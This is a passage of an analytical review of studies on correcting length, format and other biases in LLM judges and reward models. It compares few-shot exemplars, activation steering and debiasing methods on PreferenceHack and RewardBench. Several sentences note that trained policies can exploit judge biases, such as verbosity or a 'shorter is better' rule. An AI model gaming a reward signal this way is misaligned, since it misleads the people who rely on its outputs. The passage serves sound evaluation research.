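- bandwagon bias, a preference for an answer that most people supposedly chose
- authority bias, a preference for an answer that an expert supposedly endorsed
- position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the order
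- distraction, the effect of an irrelevant sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend"

Each bias had five exemplars. One asks for the formula of sulfuric acid and adds that 90% of chemistry students chose a wrong option. It then gives the correct answer and explains that the students' choice is irrelevant. Since every exemplar contains an explanation like this, the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of a written warning.

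Wang and colleagues compared the exemplars with a system prompt (standing instructions) that warned about all four biases, and with a prompt asking the judge to check itself for bias. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These are the five judges' average accuracies on Truthy-DPO, a set of paired answers, and on ten-option multiple-choice chemistry questions.

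| Test | No false claim | False claim added | Plus system prompt | Plus self-check | Plus five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired answers, false majority | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Paired answers, false expert | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Chemistry, false majority | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Chemistry, false expert | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

With exemplars, the judges were more accurate on the paired answers than they had been before anyone added a false claim, by 10 points in one test and 13 in the other, and all five judges improved in both tests. Removing a bias should bring a judge back to its original accuracy, not well above it. Exemplars look like by far the best correction here, but the false expert had lowered average accuracy by only one point, so there was almost no bias for them to remove.

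The most likely explanation is that the judge learns from the exemplars to reject whichever answer the majority or the expert is said to endorse, since that answer is wrong in every exemplar. This rule gets every test pair right, because each pair has only two answers and the false claim always supports the wrong one. It helps much less on the chemistry questions, where rejecting one option leaves nine, and there the exemplars had no clear advantage over the other two corrections.

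Exemplars might instead have made the five models better judges in general. The results for position bias count against this. There the exemplars lowered average accuracy on the paired answers by 5 points, both when the better answer came first and when it came second. (The text of the paper gives an average gain of 6% for answers in first place, which contradicts its own table.)

The distraction test is more encouraging because it puts the irrelevant sentence in the better answer in one condition and in the worse answer in the other. Without exemplars, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better answer in 45% of pairs when that answer contained the sentence and 73% when the worse answer did, a gap of 28 points. With exemplars, it scored 59% and 58%, so the gap shrank to one point, and both scores were close to the 62% it reached without any distraction. The system prompt and the self-check left the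 gap at about 30 points. This is one model on one dataset, but the result is what we would expect from a real correction, since simply rejecting the answer with the irrelevant sentence would not have closed the gap.

### Many exemplars, and larger judges

Eight exemplars may be too few. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate solutions to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10, giving it up to 128 exemplars. Without exemplars, nearly half of its ratings differed between two runs, and the ratings became more consistent as the number of exemplars grew. Adding problems and solutions without ratings made almost no difference.

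A judge can be consistent and still biased. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is extremely consistent on PreferenceHack's length pairs but gets almost all of them wrong. Song and colleagues also used GPT-4o itself, prompted without exemplars, to produce the ratings and explanations in their exemplars. If GPT-4o overrated long solutions, the exemplars would contain the same error, and adding more of them would only make the judge repeat it more reliably. The method can't correct such a bias unless the labels come from another source. GPT-4o also judged the quality of the results, so that evaluation could be biased in the same way.

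For larger judges, the bias has been measured better than the effect of exemplars on it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with matched content. It measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
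|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. Format bias therefore affects larger models too. Soumik compares nine corrections, including rubrics, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers, but describes none that uses exemplars.

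The length column shows why one set of exemplars may not suit every judge. Exemplars in which the shorter answer always wins might help Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they could give Claude Sonnet 4 a bias toward short answers that it doesn't clearly have now. (The length test has only 50 pairs, so −0.12 is within sampling error of zero.)

GPT-4o had no clear preference when the longer answer was an expanded version of the shorter one. This is surprising because it scored 3.91% on PreferenceHack, where it almost always preferred GPT-4o-mini's long summary to a person's short one. The difference is another reason to suspect that PreferenceHack's length split measures something besides length.

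### Why exemplars might do so little

Research on in-context learning offers three possible explanations for the weak results on PreferenceHack. Chai and colleagues didn't test any of them.

The exemplars may show the judge what the task looks like without conveying the rule behind the labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites a finding by Min and colleagues (2022) that the mix of labels in the exemplars affects a model's output more than whether the labels are correct. If so, the judge would learn from eight exemplars that it should answer "A" or "B", and that both occur, but not that the long summary is the worse one. An easy test would be to reverse all the labels, so that the long summary is marked as correct every time. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored about 9% on the original test, the labels would have had no effect.

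Another possibility is that the judges are too small. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models are better at using exemplars to override their existing tendencies. Judges must do this on PreferenceHack, where the exemplars contradict a preference that Qwen2.5-VL-7B follows in almost 99% of pairs. Wang and colleagues found that exemplars strongly affected larger judges, which is consistent with this explanation, but their exemplars came with explanations and concerned other biases. An eight-shot test of GPT-4o on the length split would be much better evidence.

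The third explanation is that the order and balance of the labels affect the judge more than the content does. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 tends to repeat whichever label is most common in its exemplars. Ahmad and colleagues looked for the same effect in a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, which decided whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They changed only the judge's four exemplars. In one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted between 55% and 58% when one or two of the exemplars were labelled "Yes", but 86% when three were. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

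A majority of "No" labels had no such effect, perhaps because the judge already leaned toward "Yes". Only one set of exemplars had a majority of "Yes" labels, and it also contained a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Measured accuracy also varied widely with the choice of exemplars, ranging from 53% to 71% on the same dataset across five random draws of a single exemplar.

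In PreferenceHack the labels are "A" and "B", and Chai and colleagues didn't balance them within a prompt. With eight random labels, the chance that at least six are the same letter is

$$\frac{2 \times (28 + 8 + 1)}{2^8} = \frac{74}{256} \approx 29\%$$

Six out of eight is the same proportion that misled the Llama judge. If a lopsided prompt makes a judge favour the more common letter, the judge will be right about half the time in the affected pairs, because the better answer is equally likely to be "A" or "B". On the length split, this would look like an improvement. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given the more common letter in half of the lopsided prompts, its score would have risen by about 7 points, nearly all of the observed gain, although its positivity score should then also have fallen by more than it did. Using four exemplars of each letter in every prompt, and showing each test pair in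 both orders, would rule out this explanation with little extra effort.

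## Do exemplars work better when they steer the model's activations?

On PreferenceHack, exemplars had a much larger effect when Chai and colleagues used them to change a model's activations than when they put them in the prompt. After steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the short summary in 78.37% of the length pairs, compared with 8.70% with eight exemplars in its prompt. LLaVA-OneVision-7B reached only 49.24%, no better than guessing. The steered models also had more labelled pairs and a different scoring method, so the whole difference can't be attributed to steering.

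### How an Activation Reward Model works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads. At every token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and outputs an average of their information, weighted by relevance. This output, a list of numbers, is the head's activation. A model with 7 billion parameters has several hundred heads, and some matter much more than others for a given task.

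In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai and colleagues first turn each labelled exemplar into an evaluation question. They use one template for questions about whether a single response meets a stated criterion, and another for questions about which of two responses meets it better.

They then run the model on these questions and record every head's activation at the last token. By that point the model has read the whole question, and its answer starts from there. For each head ℓ, they average the activations over the n exemplars:

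$$\mu_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_\ell(p_i, r_i, y_i)$$

Here z is the head's activation, p the prompt, r the response or responses, and y the label. Averaging tends to cancel out details that differ between exemplars, leaving what they have in common.

The next step is to choose the heads at which to insert these averages. Chai and colleagues use an adapted version of REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. Each head has a probability p of selection. At each step the algorithm draws a random subset of heads, inserts their averages, and checks how well the model then answers labelled examples. In its standard form, REINFORCE adjusts a number θ behind each probability (p is the sigmoid of θ) by

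$$\Delta\theta_\ell \propto (R - b)(m_\ell - p_\ell)$$

where R is the result for this subset, b is a typical result, and m is 1 if the subset includes the head and 0 if not. Suppose a subset does better than usual by 0.2, and a head has a selection probability of 0.3. If the subset included the head, θ rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If not, it falls in proportion to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The search runs for 600 steps.

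To score a new response, the program inserts the averages at the selected heads while the model reads the evaluation question. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes":

$$s(r \mid p) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid p,\, r,\, \text{question};\, \lambda,\, \mu)$$

where λ is the set of selected heads and μ their averages. The weights stay the same throughout. The inserted numbers are also the same for every test case, so they can't carry any information about which of two answers is better. They can only change how the rest of the model handles the answers, perhaps by making the criterion clearer, or by replacing the output of a head that responded to length.

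The formula for the average doesn't show how the labels have any effect. If the model reads a question without its label, its activation at the last token is the same whether the right answer is "Yes" or "No", so the average contains no information about which answers people prefer. The head search does use the labels. Each question probably also has a few labelled exemplars in front of it, because the supplement compares different numbers of "shots per entry". If so, the method partly compresses many few-shot prompts into one set of activations.

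Adding more shots to each entry didn't help. On RewardBench, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 68.84% with two shots per entry, 64.91% with four and 64.95% with eight, although the accompanying text describes an improvement. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 75.46% and 75.82% with two, four and twelve shots. Its eight-shot row matches LLaVA-OneVision-7B's four-shot row in every column, probably because of a copying mistake.

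### Sparse Attention Vectors

The closest rival, Sparse Attention Vectors, also works with attention heads but doesn't use the model's own answer. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for tasks such as naming the bird in a photograph or detecting a false statement about an image. All ten authors also co-wrote the Activation Reward Models paper.

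They start with about 20 labelled examples of each class and record every head's activation at the last token, as before. But they average the activations separately for each class, so every head has one average per label. To classify a new case, they compare a head's activation h with each class average μ by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

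$$\cos(h, \mu_c) = \frac{h \cdot \mu_c}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \mu_c \rVert}$$

For example, suppose a head outputs only two numbers, which average (2, 1) for pairs in which answer A is better and (1, 2) for pairs in which B is better. A new pair produces (3, 2). Its similarity is 0.99 to the first average and 0.87 to the second, so this head counts as a vote for A. Mitra and colleagues keep the 20 heads that classify the labelled examples most accurately and take the majority vote.

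On Mitra and colleagues' own tasks, using exemplars to steer the model's activations worked far better than putting them in the prompt. Steering raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy at detecting false statements about images from 34.7% to 80.8%, while four exemplars in the prompt lowered it to 25.0%. Across 16 measures and two models, four-shot prompts lowered 27 of the 32 scores. Mitra and colleagues suggest that training a multimodal model to follow instructions damages its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. This could also help explain why eight exemplars helped the two judges so little on PreferenceHack, since both judges are models of this kind.

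They also tested multimodal task vectors, an earlier method that inserts averaged activations and lets the model answer. It raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on the false statements to only 37.3%, less than half the score with Sparse Attention Vectors. Activation Reward Models are closely related to multimodal task vectors, so their small lead over Sparse Attention Vectors on PreferenceHack is surprising. The tasks are different, though, and Activation Reward Models add a score based on the probability of "Yes".

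### Scores on PreferenceHack

The table gives accuracy on the 920 test pairs in each text split. The first two columns of scores use no exemplars.

| Split | Model | Ordinary judge | Probability of "Yes" | Sparse Attention Vectors | Activation Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.41% | 17.72% | 73.50% | 78.37% |
| Length | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 14.46% | 45.54% | 45.80% | 49.24% |
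| Format | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.63% | 50.65% | 65.75% | 68.26% |
| Format | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.89% | 47.17% | 75.30% | 79.89% |
| Positivity | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.70% | 93.59% | 93.80% | 96.74% |
| Positivity | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.24% | 76.96% | 86.45% | 90.11% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the short summary almost every time before steering, but picked it in 721 of 920 pairs afterwards. Steering also moved both models from slightly favouring the unhelpful lists to rejecting them in more than two-thirds of pairs. The pattern was the same on the image splits, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 84.25% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B at 65.70% on long captions, though the doubts about the image test apply here too.

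LLaVA-OneVision-7B's 49.24% on length is harder to explain. Like the judges with eight exemplars in the prompt, the steered model didn't even learn to pick the shorter summary. Sparse Attention Vectors also failed on the same model and split, scoring 45.80%. This may be because both methods use at most 80 labelled pairs to select from hundreds of heads. Mitra and colleagues compute the class averages and test the heads on the same examples, so some heads will look accurate by luck. But this should affect Qwen2.5-VL-7B too, and both methods did much better on that model.

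Reversing all of an ordinary judge's verdicts would score higher on this split than steering does. A judge that is right 1.41% of the time would become right 98.59% of the time (assuming every verdict was readable), 20 points above the 78.37% from steering. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the reversed judge would score 85.54%, 36 points above steering. Nobody should want a judge that works this way, but reversal needs no access to activations, and a few labelled pairs would be enough to discover that it helps.

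Activation Reward Models beat Sparse Attention Vectors in all six rows, by 2.5 to 4.9 points. With 920 pairs, four of those leads are larger than sampling error. But five of the six scores for Sparse Attention Vectors, like most of the image scores, don't correspond exactly to a whole number of pairs out of 920. They may be rounded or come from a different number of pairs. Chai and colleagues also report only one score for each setting, so we can't tell how much it would change with different exemplars or another run of the head search. I would treat the two methods as roughly equal on this benchmark.

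### How much of the gain comes from the scoring method?

Chai and colleagues steer an Activation Reward Model's activations and score it by the probability of a token, and they do neither with the ordinary judge. The column for "Yes" probability without exemplars lets us separate the effects of these two changes.

| Split | Model | Gain from scoring method (points) | Further gain with steering (points) |
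|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.3 | 60.7 |
| Length | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 31.1 | 3.7 |
| Format | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Format | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2.3 | 32.7 |

For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on length, about nine-tenths of the improvement came from the scoring method alone, without exemplars. The remaining 3.7 points have a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so steering may have added nothing. In the other three rows, steering contributed most of the gain, including nearly four-fifths for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on length.

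It is unclear why the scoring method helps, partly because the main text and the printed code give different versions of the question it uses. If the scores came from the version in the code, both methods showed the model the same two summaries and the same criteria. The main difference would be that the ordinary judge writes a short explanation before its verdict, while the scored model answers immediately. The criteria include depth and level of detail, so an explanation that goes through them could easily lead the judge to choose the longer summary.

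Much of the benefit of steering on RewardBench may have come from making the model answer the question properly. With token probabilities as the score, steering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 50.06% to 77.24%, but the ordinary judge had already scored 71.97%, so the model could tell good answers from bad ones without steering. The printed code for RewardBench asks for "A" or "B", and a model that nearly always gave the same letter would score about 50%. The gain over the ordinary judge, about 5 points, is therefore the fairer measure of better judgement.

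### An uneven comparison with prompting

Steering appears to use exemplars much better than prompting does, but the two methods had different resources:

| | Exemplars in the prompt | Activation Reward Model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs available per test | 8 | up to 80 |
| Optimisation on labelled pairs | none | 600-step search over heads |
| Output | written verdict | token probability |

Chai and colleagues report in the results that they used 80 exemplars per split for steering, but add in the supplement that the method doesn't necessarily use all of them. The head search is also a form of training, because it uses labelled data to fit a probability for each of several hundred heads, although it changes no weights.

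The preprint omits two tests that would make the comparison fair. The first would use the same number of exemplars for both methods. The tester could put 80 in the prompt, which is practical for short posts and summaries (Song and colleagues used up to 128), or limit steering to eight. The second would keep eight exemplars in the prompt and read the verdict from token probabilities. If the second test gave a score of 60% on length for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of the apparent advantage of steering would disappear, while a score of 20% would mean the advantage is real.

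The comparison with GPT-4o has a similar problem. Chai and colleagues emphasise that steered models surpass it on PreferenceHack, by 78.37% to 3.91% on length. But the smaller steered model had 80 labelled examples of the bias, while GPT-4o had no exemplars, only an instruction to ignore length. The result is useful, but it is not evidence that the smaller model is the better judge.

### How many exemplars does steering need?

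Chai and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench.

| Method | Labelled examples | Overall accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 0 | 71.97% |
| Activation Reward Model | 12 | 76.06% |
| Activation Reward Model | 20 | 76.67% |
| Activation Reward Model | 40 | 75.98% |
| Activation Reward Model | 80 | 76.88% |
| Activation Reward Model | 130 | 77.24% |
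| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.56% |

Twelve examples produced most of the improvement. The paper presents the table as evidence that accuracy grows with more examples, but accuracy with 12 examples and with 130 differs by only 1.2 points, and 40 examples did slightly worse than 12. With roughly 2,500 test pairs, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It scored 73.56%, which is 3.7 points below steering with the same 130 examples, a larger gap than chance would explain. The result is encouraging for anyone with very little data, but it comes from one configuration (three passes through the examples), and fine-tuning on so few examples is sensitive to such settings. It is also weak evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of pairs.

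None of these runs used PreferenceHack, and a general benchmark is a poor guide to how many exemplars a bias correction needs. On RewardBench the model mostly has the right preferences already, and 12 exemplars may be enough to show it the form of the question. On the length split it has to reverse a preference that it follows in almost 99% of pairs. That could take more exemplars, or it could take fewer because they all illustrate the same pattern. Running the length split with 8, 12, 20 and 40 exemplars would show how the number matters, but the preprint gives only the result for the full set.

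### Narrow tasks and broad ones

Steering helps much more on some kinds of pairs than on others. The clearest case is Multimodal RewardBench, where steering raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's overall score from 48.04% to 53.75%. All of that gain came from the safety section, where accuracy rose from 4.90% to 81.62%. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 7.3 points in the other six sections. Sparse Attention Vectors scored 100% on the same safety section with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which suggests that a simple pattern separates the better answers from the worse ones there.

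Chai and colleagues attribute the gains on safety to what they call "taskness". They argue that a few examples can define a narrow task, such as separating safe from unsafe responses, but not a broad one such as mathematics, which covers many different skills. PreferenceHack also suits the method because every pair in a split has the same flaw, which makes the task narrow.

The results on Chat Hard, a section of RewardBench where many of the worse answers look good, support this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.59% as an ordinary judge and 57.06% after steering, even though up to 130 exemplars came from that section. Varying the number of exemplars moved the score between 56.44% and 60.43%, with no clear trend. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved from 40.49% to 50.31%, which is again no better than guessing. So steering can correct one known surface preference at a time, but there's no sign here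 that it makes a model generally more resistant to answers that merely look good. A developer would have to identify each bias and collect exemplars for it.

Smaller models may benefit too, although the evidence is thin. On RewardBench, granite-vision-3.1-2b rose from 50.71% as an ordinary judge to 58.17% with steering.

### Noisy exemplars

In the abstract of the July 2026 ACL version, Chai and colleagues add that Activation Reward Models remain robust to noisy exemplars and spurious reward signals. The preprint has no experiment with deliberately wrong labels, so its scores are not evidence for or against this claim.

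Some robustness to random mistakes is what one would expect from averaging. The arithmetic is simplest for Sparse Attention Vectors. Suppose that a share q of the labels is wrong at random, equally in both classes. Each class average then contains a share q of activations from the other class, and the expected difference between the two averages becomes

$$\mu_A' - \mu_B' = (1 - 2q)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

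With 20% wrong labels, the difference keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its original size, so most verdicts should stay the same. The difference disappears when 50% of the labels are wrong. This formula doesn't apply directly to an Activation Reward Model, where the labels affect verdicts through the head search and probably through the labelled shots, but random errors should mainly make the search less reliable.

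Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all point the same way. If the annotators who label the exemplars favor long answers, the averages will contain that preference too. This is the more realistic danger for length and format, and a test with randomly flipped labels wouldn't detect it. A better test would flip labels only on pairs in which the longer answer is worse, increasing the share flipped from 0% to 50% in steps, and measure when the length bias returns.

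### Who can use it, and what has followed

Steering and Sparse Attention Vectors both require access to a model's activations, so outside developers can't apply either method to GPT-4o or Claude, though the companies that own those models could. With open models, steering has a practical advantage over long prompts because new evaluations need no exemplars in the prompt after the search, which ran on a single graphics processor. With an 80-exemplar prompt, the model has to process all the exemplars again for every pair unless the result is stored.

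The preprint also leaves open whether the scores would work as a training signal. Chai and colleagues propose using them for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, but they measure only accuracy on pairs. Training would push a policy toward responses that raise the probability of "Yes", and those could be unlike anything in the exemplars.

As of October 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication of the PreferenceHack results. The closest newer work edits trained scalar reward models, which Chai and colleagues didn't test. In HARVE, Liu and colleagues use a small set of good and flawed answers to edit the final layer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* covers length and bold text, among other features of answers. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features that respond to formatting.

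## Do exemplars teach a model to judge content, or only to prefer the opposite feature?

The published scores can't answer this. After steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from about 1% to 78% on PreferenceHack's length pairs, but a model that had merely exchanged its preference for long summaries for an equally blind preference for short ones would also have improved. The argument has four steps:

1. In the length exemplars, the better answer is meant to be the shorter one every time.
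2. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai and colleagues made the exemplars and the test pairs by the same procedure.
3. The rule "pick the shorter answer" therefore gives the right label for nearly all the exemplars and nearly all the test pairs.
4. A model that learned this rule would score close to 100%, as would a model that judged the summaries perfectly by their content.

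The format split has the same problem with the rule "reject the list".

Step 3 is inferred from how Chai and colleagues built the pairs, because they don't report how often the better summary is shorter and the pairs don't appear to be public. Exceptions should be rare, since GPT-4o-mini was told to write about five sentences, and reversing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's original verdicts would make nearly all of them correct. The format split is less certain, because some of the replies people preferred may also contain lists.

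Besides length and lists, a model could use prose style as a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini wrote the worse answer in all six splits and the better answer in none, so a model could score well by rejecting answers in GPT-4o-mini's style.

The search for attention heads may even favour over-correction. The imaginary reward model adds 0.006 per word, so it can prefer an answer that is 200 words longer but 1.0 lower in quality. Removing the bonus gives the better answer a lead of 1.0, while reversing it, so that each word subtracts 0.006, gives a lead of 2.2. If all the labelled pairs look like this, a search that rewards correct verdicts does not penalise the reversal. But if the better answer is 200 words longer, with the same gap in quality, the reversed bonus leaves it 0.2 behind and the model gets the pair wrong.

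Like PreferenceHack, the format-bias test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) covers only one direction. It uses 500 samples from a mathematics dataset, in which the wrong answers have equations, headings and labels and the correct answers are plain text. A judge that always picked the plain answer would get a perfect score on this test too.

### What models infer when two rules fit the examples

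Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 deliberately ambiguous exemplars. One prompt contained 16 reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. These labels fit a rule about sentiment and a rule about topic equally well. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

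On reviews, GPT-3 generally followed sentiment, with or without instruction tuning, and ignored length, punctuation and individual words. Natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, is the most relevant task for reward models because its rival rule compared the lengths of two texts. On this task, the instruction-tuned version followed length in 27.3% of the test cases and meaning in the rest. The version without instruction tuning followed length in 52.3%, close to no preference.

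Si and colleagues then tried to teach the length rule by changing half of the exemplars so that the labels matched length rather than meaning. The tuned model followed length in only 40.1% of cases. Adding a sentence to each exemplar that explained its label in terms of length raised this to 53.8%. In general, exemplars and instructions had the least effect when the model already strongly preferred another feature.

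This is mildly encouraging, since a tuned model seems to favour meaning when the exemplars allow it. But the exemplars in PreferenceHack's length split may not allow it, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B's existing preference for long summaries contradicts nearly every label. To fit the labels, the model has to change how it judges, and learning to pick the shorter summary is simpler than learning to judge quality better. The positivity split is closer to the GPT-3 experiment, because the model's existing judgement agrees with 88.70% of the labels there.

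Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found much more reliance on shortcuts. They put four labelled reviews in a prompt and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every review with one of the labels. Then they added the same sentence to test reviews that deserved the other label. The accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on one set of film reviews. The smaller OPT-2.7B fell from 89.3% to 30.7% on product reviews, so the added sentence reversed most of its verdicts. When the test reviews didn't contain the sentence, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in nearly every case, so the sentence had not simply spoiled the exemplars.

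With eight exemplars, planting the shortcut sentence in one of them lowered accuracy more than planting it in four. Tang and colleagues also used style as the shortcut by rewriting reviews in Biblical or Shakespearean English, and accuracy again fell noticeably. This is their closest experiment to format bias, since a style runs through the whole text and can't be spotted as one odd sentence.

"Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners" concludes that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but its results only partly support this. When the shortcut was a single word, OPT-13B lost 20 points on average over three datasets, while the smaller OPT models lost 6 to 10. When it was a sentence, all four models lost 30 to 34 points, with no clear trend by model size. When the task was instead to find the director's name in a question about a film, the larger OPT models mostly lost less than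 the smaller ones.

The two experiments probably gave different results because they used such different features and models. A sentence that appears word for word in the exemplars and the test is easier to pick up than a difference in length, and GPT-2 and OPT are weaker than GPT-3 and have no instruction tuning. PreferenceHack falls somewhere between the two experiments because length is less conspicuous than a repeated sentence but distinguishes the two answers in every exemplar.

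Neither experiment tested a scalar reward model or any judge comparing two answers, and all the models date from 2022 or earlier. The experiments are good evidence that exemplars can teach a shortcut, but not of how often this happens in a current judge. Wang and colleagues' exemplars about false majorities raised larger judges' accuracy above its original level, which is more direct evidence, although it concerns a different bias. For steering, we have only an argument from how the method works. Averaging activations preserves what the exemplars have in common, and in the length split they all have a shorter winner.

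### What over-correction costs

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of what else a reward model can lose along with its length preference. They trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on the WebGPT preferences and compared a standard model with two existing corrections and their own method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM).

ALBM has one output for quality, q, and another for length, ℓ. Training pushes the correlation between q and length toward zero and makes ℓ follow length as closely as possible. A third output, w, reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

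$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x)\,\ell(x, y)$$

The value of w should be high for a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, because people tend to want a full explanation, and low for a question about what makes garlic spicy.

The table converts the failure rates that Bu and colleagues report into accuracies.

| Reward model | Overall | "Length-sensitive" pairs | "Length-neutral" pairs | Gap (points) |
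|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.23% | 80.55% | 35.84% | +44.71 |
| Training data balanced by length | 59.06% | 55.69% | 62.79% | −7.10 |
| Separate length output, then discarded | 57.92% | 54.92% | 60.95% | −6.03 |
| ALBM | 63.18% | 69.51% | 53.45% | +16.06 |

The names of the two groups are slightly misleading. The "length-neutral" pairs are probably those in which the annotator chose the shorter answer, because Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and the standard model does far worse than chance on this group. If so, both older corrections overshot, turning a large gap in favour of long answers into a small one in favour of short answers. They also lost 3 to 4 points of overall accuracy. ALBM left a gap of 16 points and was the most accurate, though only by about one point.

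The harm was greater after reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 125 in length, compared with 198 before training and 261 with the standard reward model. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies on length-sensitive data, it preferred the balanced policy's answers in 20% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 56%. With ALBM, the figures were 40% and 30%. GPT-4o may itself be biased about length, but the drop from 198 to 125 doesn't depend on any judge. A reward model that slightly favours short answers can make a policy terse.

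One-directional exemplars are a stronger correction than either of these. Balancing the training data removes the relation between length and the label, whereas PreferenceHack's length exemplars reverse it completely. They could therefore do more harm on prompts that call for long answers, but nobody appears to have measured this.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge for length on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries in which people scored longer summaries higher. The correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries, lowering its score from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.52, but this drop is harder to interpret because GPT-4 ranked the answers and may itself have been biased toward long ones. The same correction helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't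 share the judge's preference for presentation.

Over-correction can also be subtler than a preference for short answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions not to reward answers for looking well cited. Under the strictest instructions, commercial judges never picked the worse answer because of its citations, and they still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time. The risk was that when both answers were correct but one gave more complete reasoning, a strict judge might call a tie and miss a real difference. If exemplars against padding have a similar effect, a test that uses only obvious cases won't detect it.

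### In defence of one-directional exemplars

The best reply is that exemplars are supposed to specify a preference. Chai and colleagues describe a developer who discovers that a policy is exploiting verbosity and supplies a few examples with low scores for the verbose answer and high scores for the honest alternative. If the developer wants one-line summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model that picks the shorter summary is working as intended, and it hardly matters whether it can judge quality in any deeper way.

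This is a good defence of the method for grading finished summaries of that kind. It is weaker for training, because a policy can exploit "shorter is better" too, for example by summarizing a post about an unpaid rent bill in one word. Under this defence, the scores would show that exemplars can redirect a judge's preference on one task, which is useful, but not that the judge has become harder to exploit.

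It is also quite plausible that the model learns a rule against padding. GPT-4o-mini was told to repeat itself, so repetition distinguishes the two summaries about as well as length does. A rule against padding would be much better than a rule against length, since a model that rejects repetition would not necessarily reject a long answer full of useful detail. PreferenceHack does not pair long, useful answers with short, poor ones, so its scores are equally consistent with both rules.

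Chai and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, that steering may make shallow exploits harder to find because it acts on a model's internal representations as well as its output. The ACL version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* more confidently claims robustness to "spurious reward signals", but its abstract doesn't define the phrase, and the evaluation it names is PreferenceHack. If the spurious signals are the extra length and the lists in the worse answers, the claim only restates the PreferenceHack scores. Robustness to a spurious pattern in the exemplars would answer the objection, but showing it requires a test in which the pattern stops predicting the label.

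The scores offer only a little support for the defence. If "pick the shorter" were an easy rule to learn, steering should have brought both models close to 100%, and neither got there. But a model that had only partly learned this shortcut would look the same in these scores as one that had only partly learned to judge content. For example, if Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the shorter summary in 78% of pairs and behaved as before in the rest, it would get almost exactly its actual score.

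### A test that would decide the matter

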